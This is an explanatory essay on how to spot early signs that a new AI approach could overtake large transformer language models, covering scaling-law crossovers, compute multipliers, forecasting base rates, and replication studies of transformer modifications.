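# Early signs that a new AI paradigm could overtake the leading one

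## What overtaking would mean and what makes a sign useful

In artificial intelligence, a paradigm is a general way of building and training systems. The leading one has changed before. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units. By the early 1970s most researchers preferred programs that followed rules written by people. Much larger neural networks later came back into favor, and every large language model is one. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, covers this history and the people who now want to change the paradigm again.

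It matters a good deal whether a new paradigm succeeds, and whether anyone outside the laboratories developing it could see it coming. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment, a bet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that computing power will remain important. A different approach could upset those plans, and it could come from companies that no regulator is watching.

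### The incumbent

The *incumbent* approach, used to build ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and behind today's strongest AI systems, is the large transformer language model, trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the hundreds of billions, to make the correct tokens more probable. The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, computes how much weight to give each earlier token when interpreting the current one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned rewards more likely. At first, most rewards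 came from people rating answers, but increasingly they come from programs that check answers to coding and mathematics problems.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that since January 2025, improvements have increasingly come from the stages after text training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Challengers are therefore trying to catch up with a paradigm that is still improving.

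### Three kinds of change

The phrase "new paradigm" covers changes of very different depth.

A *component swap* replaces one part inside the transformer and, however useful, leaves the transformer as the leading paradigm. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka compared GPT-2, from 2019, with models from 2024 and 2025 and was struck by how similar they still are. Developers had changed the way the network represents word order (the newer method is called RoPE), adopted a more efficient form of attention, and replaced one activation function, the small formula that shapes a unit's output, with another. *LeRoPE* (2026), a more recent example, describes a version of RoPE in which training sets certain frequencies.

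A *new architecture or training method* is a larger change but keeps the rest of the approach. The transformer was one such change. Many earlier language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time and passes a running summary forward. Researchers replaced the LSTM with the transformer but still trained models to predict text. Current candidates include hybrids, which replace much of the attention with something that needs less computation, and text diffusion models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of producing it token by token. Raschka points out in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that some of these alternatives aim at efficiency and others at better performance.

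A *different learning approach* changes what a system learns from or how it learns. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that learn a compressed model of the world from sights and sounds and make predictions within that model, without reproducing every word or pixel. David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind, wants systems that learn from their own trial and error, with no human data. Many of these researchers want better *sample efficiency*, also called data efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data.

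Ideas from one paradigm can be used in another. Reinforcement learning was DeepMind's main programme before the transformer took over, and it is now a stage in training transformers. The startup Unreasonable Labs wants to add symbolic reasoning, the descendant of those hand-written rules, to a language model. An idea can therefore succeed completely without its inventors' system replacing the leading one, because the leading system's developers can adopt it.

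### Winning on cost, on one task, or in general

A *challenger* is a different way of building or training AI that might outperform the incumbent. *Overtaking* happens when the challenger reaches higher general capability than the incumbent has at that time. A challenger that only matches the language models of two years ago has not overtaken the incumbent, because language models have improved since then. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, described today's general-purpose world models to the publication Transformer as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which places them at a stage that language models passed years ago.

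Winning on one task is common and is weak evidence that a new paradigm will overtake the leading one. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish without studying human games. Waymo's system can drive a car, which a chatbot cannot, and has covered more than 200 million miles, but it cannot write an essay. Neither threatened the leading paradigm as a general system.

An efficiency advantage is harder to classify. An architecture that gives the same answers on half the hardware is commercially valuable but no more capable. If it saves compute in training, though, its developers can use the saved compute for a larger training run, which may make it the more capable one. If it saves compute only in running a finished model, the saving improves capability less directly, for example by letting the model work longer on each question.

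General capability has no single agreed measure either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current abilities "jagged", strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, and warns that test scores tend to overstate practical usefulness. A challenger with different strengths might lead on half the tests and trail on the rest for some time. A fair comparison would need a wide range of tasks, chosen before the results were known.

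### Scaling laws in words

Much of the evidence about challengers takes the form of *scaling laws*, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. For language models the error is usually the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers count training compute in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations. If they subtract the error that no amount of training could remove, then plot the remaining error against FLOP on axes where each step multiplies the value by ten, the points tend to fall along a straight downward line.

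Two numbers determine that line. The *exponent* sets its steepness, so with a larger exponent, every tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the error. The *coefficient* shifts the whole line up or down without tilting it. A challenger with a better coefficient has the same proportional advantage at every scale, whereas the advantage from a better exponent grows with compute. A challenger with a better exponent may still start out behind, in which case the two lines meet at a *crossover point*, the amount of compute beyond which the challenger has the lower error. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale.

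Researchers usually express such an advantage as a *compute multiplier*, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one at a given level of performance. A multiplier of 1.2 means that the old method needs 20% more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured multipliers for many of the changes in language models since the LSTM. Most component swaps had multipliers below 2, and undoing several of the swaps made since 2017 at once barely changed the exponent relating performance to compute. The step from LSTM to transformer had a much larger multiplier, which grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute at a modest level of performance, 29 times at a more demanding level, and an estimated 77 times or so at the compute levels of 2017.

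These experiments used small models, of at most 29 million parameters. The exact figures also depend on *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training and that can change results considerably. Gundlach and colleagues allow that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the pattern shows why a reader who sees a multiplier also needs to know at what scale researchers measured it and whether it was growing.

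### Three tests for a sign

A useful sign has to be visible to outsiders. They can see published papers and public benchmark results, but a training run inside a company may leave no public trace until a product appears. Two participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named as a milestone the point when companies start keeping models internal for a competitive edge in research. If that became normal practice, outsiders would have less evidence when they most needed it.

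A useful sign also has to appear early enough to act on. The *lead time* is the interval between when an observer could have read the sign and the overtaking. How much is enough depends on the observer. An investor can sell in a day, while a legislature may need years to act. Early evidence also tends to be weak. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale may look modest in small experiments, so that nobody recognises it before committing substantial compute.

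A useful sign must also be rarer when no overtaking follows. Exciting news fails this test more often than the others. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of LeCun's company AMI Labs, predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". If he is right, good and bad investments will both carry the label, so it won't help investors tell them apart.

To illustrate the third test with invented numbers, suppose historians followed 100 challengers and 4 eventually overtook the incumbent of their day. The sign is a published scaling curve steeper than the incumbent's.

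| | Overtook | Did not overtake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appeared | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| No sign | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The *base rate*, which is how often overtaking happens regardless of any sign, is 4%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that prove right, here 3 of 15, or 20%. *Recall* is the share of real events that raised an alarm, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Overtaking is therefore five times as likely after an alarm as the base rate, but four in five alarms are still false. Suppose the three correct alarms came five years, three years, and six months ahead. For an observer who needs a year to respond, the last alarm comes too late, so useful recall drops to 2 of 4, or 50%.

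*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports 27% precision and 63% recall for a signature meant to anticipate surges in AI research topics, against a base rate of 13.5%. Most of the signature's positive predictions were therefore wrong.

The base rate depends heavily on the reference group. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) tested his own company's detector of rising topics in the biomedical literature. Of its 120 picks, 85 at least tripled their yearly number of papers within three years. The same number of random picks from all topics would have included 1.8 such topics on average, which makes the detector look about 47 times better than chance. Random picks from the detector's own shortlist would have included 26.7, which reduces the advantage to about threefold. Gracia developed the detector with the outcomes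 already known, so even the threefold advantage is weak evidence of how well it will perform in the future. His warning about reference groups still holds, and it also applies to AI, where "every architecture anyone has published" and "every architecture a large laboratory has trained at scale" would give very different base rates.

Gracia therefore wants forecasters to fix the date, the candidates, the rule for success and the comparison with chance before the outcome is known. In an earlier round of his own work, the best combination of methods scored 88 when he chose it after seeing the results and 82 when he chose it without seeing them. Hindsight is a bigger problem for AI paradigms, because there have been so few overtakings that almost any rule can be made to fit them.

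Observers disagree about how much warning to expect. Some expect years of visible signs, because the transformer took five years to get from publication to ChatGPT. Others expect far less. Steven Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate a "seemingly irrelevant" approach from superintelligence. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that most of the transformer's five years went into scaling up, which the industry has already done.

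### Choosing signs by mapping milestones

*Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) proposes a way to choose which of the many possible signs deserve attention. First, experts from varied fields name milestones on the way to some transformative event. Experts then draw a map in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries, named after the birds that miners once carried underground to detect bad air. Progress on these milestones should lead to progress on many others.

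In a partial trial, they defined the event as an AI system performing like an average adult on the cognitive skills that economically relevant tasks require. They interviewed 25 experts, nine in machine learning and the rest in fields from animal cognition to philosophy, and asked questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do. They turned each limitation into a milestone. The two milestones with the most arrows were *symbol-like representations*, meaning abstract and separable internal descriptions that a system can recombine, and *flexible memory*, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge. They reasoned that flexible memory should help a system learn continually, cope with changing data and plan when rewards come late.

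Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map without the experts and called the results preliminary. They also recognised that experts might never agree on one map, that machine-learning researchers might favour their own specialities, and that publishing a list of key milestones could speed up work on them. In a later version, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), they still called the method a prototype. The method is appealing because it asks experts why one advance should lead to another, whereas surveys had mostly asked for dates.

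This method can mislead someone looking for a challenger, because the leading paradigm may reach a milestone itself. The experts' list of things deep learning had yet to achieve included grammar, reading comprehension and answering questions about images. Large transformer models have since learned to do all of these, so treating any of them as the mark of a new paradigm would have raised a false alarm. Continual learning, also on the list, is a better sign for now, because developers normally freeze a language model's parameters after training. A map of arrows also gives no estimate of how often a canary milestone is reached and little follows.

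*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding informative questions, instead starts from the forecast and looks for "cruxes", smaller questions whose answers would help a forecaster update efficiently on a large one. For a US recession within two years, one candidate is whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or shrink in the next six months. By that standard, the steep scaling curve in the invented example is a fairly good crux, because its appearance would raise the forecast for that challenger from 4% to 20%, and its absence would lower it to about 1%.

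## Scaling curves: does the challenger improve faster with more compute?

A steeper scaling curve is an attractive sign because researchers can measure it while the challenger is still behind. They train a series of small models of increasing size, fit a curve to the errors, and calculate where it will pass below the incumbent's. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra, which also shows that the forecast can easily be off by years.

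### Calculating the crossover

The usual scaling law for compute is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

A scaling curve can be written as L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ), where C is training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the loss of the best model that can be trained with that much compute. E is the irreducible error, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The term A·C^(−γ) is the reducible error, the only part that a better architecture can lower. A tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the reducible error if the exponent γ (gamma) is 0.15, and 32% if it is 0.17.

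In this form A is the reducible error at a single FLOP, a scale at which nobody trains anything. Researchers therefore often pick a reference amount of compute, C₀, and write

L(C) = E + A·(C/C₀)^(−γ)

so that A becomes the reducible error at C₀. Let the subscript 1 mark the incumbent and 2 the challenger, and assume that both have the same E because they predict the same text. The curves meet where

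A₁·(C/C₀)^(−γ₁) = A₂·(C/C₀)^(−γ₂)

Multiplying both sides by (C/C₀)^(γ₂) and dividing by A₁ gives (C/C₀)^(γ₂−γ₁) = A₂/A₁. The crossover point is therefore

C = C₀·(A₂/A₁)^(1/(γ₂−γ₁))

The formula raises A₂/A₁, the challenger's handicap at the reference scale, to the power of one divided by the gap between the exponents. This power is large because the gaps are small in practice.

The compute multiplier follows in the same way. A challenger trained with C FLOP reaches a reducible error of A₂·(C/C₀)^(−γ₂). Setting the incumbent's reducible error equal to that, solving for the compute the incumbent needs, and dividing by C gives

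M(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/γ₁) · (C/C₀)^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

The first factor is the multiplier at the reference scale. The second is always 1 if the exponents are equal, and it grows with compute if the challenger's exponent is larger.

In an invented example, the challenger has 20% more reducible error than the incumbent at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the incumbent's exponent is 0.15. Error falls so slowly with compute that the incumbent could match the challenger using only 30% of the challenger's compute. The table shows the multiplier at larger scales for two possible values of the challenger's exponent. A multiplier above 1 means the challenger is ahead.

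| Challenger's training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier if its exponent is 0.17 | Multiplier if its exponent is 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 10²² | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| 10²⁶ | 3.5 | 1.01 |

With an exponent of 0.17, the crossover falls near 9×10²¹ FLOP, and with 0.16 it falls near 8×10²⁵, so an error of 0.01 in the exponent shifts the crossover by a factor of about 10,000. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, training compute would take more than six years to grow from the lower crossover to the higher one.

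Careful experiments can tell the two cases apart early on. By 10²⁰ FLOP, the challenger's extra error has shrunk from 20% to 9% in the first case and to 15% in the second. With many well-behaved data points, the statistical error on an exponent can be as small as 0.001, which would move the first crossover only between about 6×10²¹ and 1.5×10²² FLOP. Systematic error is the greater danger. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty in their extrapolations to come from how well they tuned each model, the dataset and the value they assumed for E. Other researchers, fitting curves to similar web text, estimated E at between 1.68 and 2.01.

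### Early evidence that architecture only shifts the curve

For years, the evidence suggested that changing the architecture would not produce a crossover. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments at Baidu that used about 50 years of processor time. The team trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of a dataset, searched for the best model size at each step, and plotted error against the amount of data.

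Better architectures lowered these curves without changing their slope. The LSTM and another recurrent design, the recurrent highway network, pass information forward in different ways, yet both had an exponent of about 0.066, equal to within 1%. Two very different speech recognisers shared an exponent of about 0.30. Hestness and colleagues had found nothing that changed the exponent for a given task, and they concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets, because the relative gains should carry over to large ones. If that held everywhere, a challenger that trailed on small datasets would also trail on large ones.

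Five years later, *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result for machine translation. It compared three models of about 300 million parameters: a standard translation transformer, a hybrid that replaced the transformer's text-producing half with an LSTM, and a single-stack transformer like those in the GPT series. The same exponent fitted all three, which means that a weaker architecture can catch up at any level of performance by using a constant factor more data. The exponent was about a quarter when data was the bottleneck, so a 5% worse coefficient would require about 22% more data. Training on machine-translated sentences instead of human translations had a larger effect, because it made the exponent itself noticeably worse.

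Neither group compared a transformer with a model that doesn't contain one, which is the comparison that matters most here. None of the Baidu networks was a transformer, and all three translation models contained one. Bansal and colleagues warned in a footnote that their finding might not hold for very different architectures. Both groups also plotted error against data, but a crossover in compute depends on how many operations each architecture performs on that data as well. Two designs that learn equally well from the same dataset can therefore have different curves when error is plotted against compute.

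Historical records could not settle the question either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared about 90 statistical models of how 231 published language models had performed. It chose one that gave every architecture the same exponents, but versions in which exponents differed between architectures or changed over the years predicted held-out results almost as well. Published results come from models with different data, tuning and sizes, so someone who collects them may see rapid progress without being able to tell whether the curves are shifting or steepening.

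The older view still has support. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that scaling exponents seem to depend more on data than on architecture and calls this a puzzle. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues from theory that generic mechanisms determine the exponents of today's language models.

### The transformer's steeper curve

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, split into tokens the same way. The transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. To be fair to the older LSTM design, they searched for the best learning rate separately for each architecture at 11 sizes. They used a single LSTM layer because two layers did worse at every scale, and they removed dropout, a traditional LSTM setting, because it hurt performance on this much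 data.

The transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. By the multiplier formula, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The advantage therefore grows from 7.9 times, at the loss a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, to an estimated 77 times at 2017 budgets. Extending the curves further, to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a large budget in 2023, gives an advantage of 352 times for transformers sized by pre-2022 rules.

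Extrapolated downward, the two fitted curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, a thousand times below the 10¹⁶ FLOP at which the fits begin. The LSTM would thus have led only in tiny runs, if at all, and an observer comparing a tuned pair of small models would have seen the transformer ahead. But that observer would have underestimated the size of the lead. At the scale where the multiplier is 7.9, the LSTM has only about 15% more reducible error than a transformer trained with equal compute. Someone who assumed the multiplier would stay at 7.9 would have underestimated it by a factor of more than forty at the compute budgets of 2023.

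Even the figure of 7.9 overstates the early transformer's advantage, because it is for a modern version with improvements made after 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues took the multipliers from individual training runs rather than the fitted curves, the modern transformer was 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM and 2.7 times as efficient as a 2017-style transformer. The 2017 design was therefore only about 2.2 times as efficient as the LSTM. A gain that small is hard to distinguish from those of ordinary improvements. Better normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network within a steady range, made training 1.87 times as efficient on its own.

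The large multipliers are extrapolations and, like the results of the crossover formula, are sensitive to the estimated exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic improvements they considered combined to cut the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3,360. When they changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, that factor ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the work put the transformer's advantage in 2017 at a factor of 91, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

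*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) independently reached a similar estimate, putting the multiplier between 20 and 50. It used the translation results in the original 2017 transformer paper. The best earlier model for English to French had needed 7.7×10¹⁹ FLOP, and the smaller of the two transformers did at least as well with 3.3×10¹⁸. The larger transformer performed about as well as a group of older networks that had used roughly 50 times its compute. A careful reader could have done this arithmetic in 2017, so strong evidence was public from the start. But it came from one task, with each model tested at a single scale, so it did not show whether the advantage would grow with more compute.

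A method with a steeper scaling curve can also look like a failure at small scale. Sanderson and colleagues sorted innovations into those that help at every scale and those that pay off mainly with more compute, and tested some of each on small GPT-style models of two sizes. The first kind saved compute at both sizes, by a factor of up to 3.5 when combined. The second kind made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, so a researcher who tested only the smaller size would have abandoned them.

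Forethought argues, in contrast, that methods that improve steeply with compute become easier to notice as budgets grow, so they cannot stay hidden for long. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for a good one, and researchers would not need much skill to notice. But the sign is clearest when the challenger is about to win or has already won, so it gives little or no advance warning.

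### A steeper curve inside the incumbent

The strongest recent evidence that architecture can change the scaling exponent comes from work on the transformer itself. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made transformers deeper during training.

A transformer is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them. Deeper stacks can represent more complex patterns but use more compute per token. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which suggests that a deep stack wastes compute early in training. In the most successful version, the model starts with an opening group of layers, two consecutive cores and a closing group. About three-quarters of the way through training, the program copies both cores and adds the copies to the stack, and all four continue training separately. The largest such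 model began with 5 billion parameters and 35 layers and ended with 7.4 billion parameters and 53 layers.

The design includes a second change, called a boundary operator. In a standard transformer, each layer adds to the signal running through the stack, so the signal grows and each later layer contributes a smaller share of it. The boundary operator rescales the signal between groups of layers and mixes the first group's output back in. On its own, it gave a multiplier of 1.12 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.25 at 10²⁰.

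These changes could improve the exponent as well as the coefficient, because the best model for a larger budget is also deeper. If deeper models waste a larger fraction of their layers, the saving grows with compute. Chen and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but they tested one consequence of it. When they widened models without deepening them, the boundary operator still helped, but by a constant factor. They also found that, at 10²⁰ FLOP, predictions kept changing substantially until layer 36 in the growing model and until layer 24 in an otherwise similar model that did not grow.

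Chen and colleagues spent much of their effort on tuning, because a poorly tuned rival can create a false difference between slopes. For each architecture, they searched separately for the basic hyperparameters, the number of training tokens per parameter, when to grow the model (where that applied), and a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger. Standard transformers did best with about 5 tokens per parameter and growing ones with 7 or 8. When they gave a model with the boundary operator the standard transformer's settings, it still beat the standard transformer at each size, but its advantage no longer grew with scale. The team suggests that earlier researchers missed the effect because they had not tuned and scaled each design separately.

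The growing model had an exponent of 0.1168, against 0.1113 for the standard one. The multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰, where the growing model had about 5% less reducible error at equal compute. The gain also held for training time measured on the researchers' own hardware. A second set of models, trained on text filtered for educational value, showed a similar difference in exponents and a multiplier of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

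Chen and colleagues then forecast the loss of the 7.4-billion-parameter model using only the smaller models trained on the educational text. The larger model used 1.2×10²¹ FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than forecast, which is slightly better. The fitted curves give a multiplier of 1.8 at that scale and project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, which Chen and colleagues describe as the compute used for a modern pretraining run.

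This is better evidence than a fitted curve alone, because the model could have missed the forecast. But it tests only one of the two curves, because the researchers did not train a standard transformer with the same compute. The figure of 1.8 therefore still depends on extrapolating the standard model's results. The projection extends to 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight thousand times the compute of the largest run.

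The measured exponents show how much the size of a change in exponent can vary. The two studies used different datasets and training set-ups, so only exponents within the same row are comparable.

| Change | Old exponent | New exponent | Growth in multiplier per tenfold compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | 0.067 | 0.093 | about 140% | Gundlach and colleagues |
| 2017-style to modern transformer | 0.089 | 0.093 | about 11% | Gundlach and colleagues |
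| Standard to growing transformer | 0.1113 | 0.1168 | about 12% | Chen and colleagues |

Gundlach and colleagues describe the post-2017 changes as having almost no effect on scaling, while Chen and colleagues call a difference of about the same relative size an improvement in the exponent. The two descriptions are compatible because a gain of 11% or 12% per tenfold increase in compute is small within a typical experiment but substantial over five or six such increases. It is still far smaller than the transformer's gain over the LSTM. At the rate Chen and colleagues project, the multiplier for the growing model would not reach 10 until about 10³⁷ FLOP. A headline about a better exponent could describe any row of this table, so an observer needs to know how much steeper the challenger's curve is.

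Model growth is also not a full challenger, since it still produces a transformer that learns by predicting text. A similar steepening may already have happened with mixture-of-experts, a widely used design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that it gives a constant multiplier of 2. Forethought points to two other studies, one of which estimated a multiplier of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

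Such improvements delay the crossover for any challenger. In the invented example, the challenger with an exponent of 0.17 overtakes the incumbent near 9×10²¹ FLOP. If the incumbent's developers raise their own exponent by 5%, from 0.15 to 0.1575, and nothing else changes, the crossover moves to about 2×10²⁴ FLOP. A forecast that treats the incumbent's curve as fixed will therefore tend to place the crossover too early.

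The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with growing budgets. The models' multiplier rises by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays flat against an ordinary transformer if the gain over that transformer is assumed to be constant. A startup could therefore truthfully advertise a growing advantage over an outdated design while making no progress against the models it hopes to replace.

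### From prediction error to general capability

If the tuning is fair and the forecast holds at a larger scale, a steeper curve is good evidence that the challenger will predict text better than the incumbent with the same compute. Better prediction usually brings better performance on tasks. Chen and colleagues checked this with CORE, a set of 22 tests of skills such as reading comprehension, common sense and simple algorithms. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, they forecast 0.384 for their largest model, and it scored 0.387.

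That score matches an estimate for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which used about 20 times as much compute. Most of that twentyfold saving comes from different training data and the many other improvements to transformers after 2020, rather than from growth. On the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues' curves imply that a standard transformer trained with their setup would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing one to match various GPT-3 models.

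The benefits were also uneven across tasks. At a given loss, the growing models did better than the standard trend predicts, notably on matching nested brackets and several reading tests. Five of the 22 tasks gave little useful signal at these sizes, because scores stayed near or below chance or didn't rise steadily with training. A loss curve averages over everything in the text, so it can fall smoothly while particular abilities improve a lot or not at all.

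Text prediction is also only one part of training today's strongest systems. Forethought judges that reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with the model reasoning step by step, has probably produced the largest single leap of the past few years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Nobody has measured a clean scaling curve for this stage across architectures. A challenger could lose the lead from a multiplier of 3 in text prediction if it responded poorly to reinforcement learning, or overtake without any lead if it responded unusually well.

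The comparison also assumes that both systems predict the same tokens in the same text, because otherwise their losses are not comparable. Most component swaps and new architectures meet this condition, but LeCun's world models and Silver's trial-and-error learning systems do not, because neither is designed to predict the next word. Researchers can compare such a system with the incumbent only on tasks that both attempt, and a steeper curve there may reflect only faster progress on those tasks.

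## How often promising small-scale results have held up

A promising result in small models is a useful sign only if such results usually hold up when others repeat them and when the models get larger. Two teams have measured how often published changes to the transformer's components hold up. Each team rebuilt the changes in a single codebase and compared every modified model with an unmodified one trained the same way. Challengers that replace attention or the whole network are too few and too different from one another for that kind of audit, so the evidence about them comes from the history of each one.

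### Fifty-one variants at 223 million parameters

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to the transformer, but language model developers had adopted very few. Narang, Fedus and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained a baseline transformer with 223 million parameters, and each modified version, on about 34 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned the models on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and ran a separate test on translation. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, apart from using a different optimizer for a few modified versions, and where possible also held either the parameter count or the number of operations constant.

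Of the 51 variants in Narang and colleagues' main results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, but that count overstates the gains. One of the 15 beat the baseline by 0.004, less than the variation of about 0.005 between repeated short runs of the baseline. Another, a more elaborate way of choosing the next word, ran almost 40% slower. Most of the clear improvements were small changes, added parameters or computation, or had been developed by their inventors in the same codebase the study used. The last group suggests that some published gains depend on details of the original code.

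Fixed hyperparameters might have been unfair to some of the variants. To check, the team tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

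The few clear winners included gated activation functions such as SwiGLU, a simpler normalisation method called RMS norm, and mixture-of-experts. SwiGLU and RMS norm are now standard in open language models, and the largest open models use mixture-of-experts. A clear gain in somebody else's controlled test was a good sign that a change would last, unlike publication alone.

### Nineteen newer changes and a noise floor

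A team at Tencent has since repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 modifications, though they count 20 because they include the unmodified baseline. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 *downstream tasks*, which test what a trained model can do, such as answer science questions or complete a story.

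Two training runs of the same design get different scores because each starts from different random parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The standard deviation of those scores, 0.21 percentage points, is the *noise floor*. A new design that scores 0.2 points higher may be no better, since retraining the old one can produce the same difference. The team treated a gap of more than two standard deviations, or about 0.4 points, as worth noticing. Six changes beat the baseline by that much, six fell below it by that much, and seven landed in between.

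Testing many changes at once also raises the chance that a useless one will pass. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 19 passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The *Bonferroni correction* compensates by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each change here had to pass at 0.05/19, or about 0.26%. Two changes met this threshold. Softpick, which sets the smaller attention weights to exactly zero, scored 0.9 points above the baseline, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation steps, scored 0.7 points above it.

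When Zhao and colleagues moved to 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed in all three attempts. Each time, the calculations broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. They attribute the failures to a known weakness of normalising after a layer's output joins the main signal, which lets the signal's variance grow with depth. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Softpick trained normally at this size and stayed ahead of the baseline.

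Even two survivors is arguably too many, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. An ordinary t-test, which allows for that, gives an 11% chance of a gap as large as HybridNorm's if the change did nothing, before any correction. Softpick also had three runs, and Zhao and colleagues' t-test for it gives 0.5%, which becomes 10% after multiplying by 19, so nothing passed by this stricter standard.

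But a strict correction also rejects small gains that are real. At 3 billion parameters, the team retrained seven designs that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion, and all seven again beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of them combined two components already in common use, and its gain in the smaller model had been indistinguishable from noise. Softpick dropped from first to sixth of the seven. The team trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run might explain part of the advantage, but only a very unlucky one could explain all of it. Most likely, several of these changes do help a little, and a test at 1.2 billion parameters is more reliable for finding whether a change helps than for finding which change helps most.

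### Nearly the same loss, much lower accuracy

Two of the failures would have looked much less serious on a plot of loss, which matters to anyone who follows scaling curves. Standard attention uses a formula called softmax to make the weights on earlier tokens add up to one. Sigmoid Attention drops that requirement and sets each weight separately. Its final loss was 2.55, a little over 2% higher than the baseline's 2.49, but its accuracy fell by 16 points, from 48% to 32%. SSMax, which rescales the softmax according to the length of the text, had a 3% higher loss and lost 6 points of accuracy.

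On a task that requires the model to supply the last word of a passage, Sigmoid Attention's score fell from 42% to nearly zero. Zhao and colleagues think it could no longer concentrate on the one earlier word that mattered. Predicting most words in ordinary text doesn't require that kind of lookup, so losing the ability barely affects the average loss.

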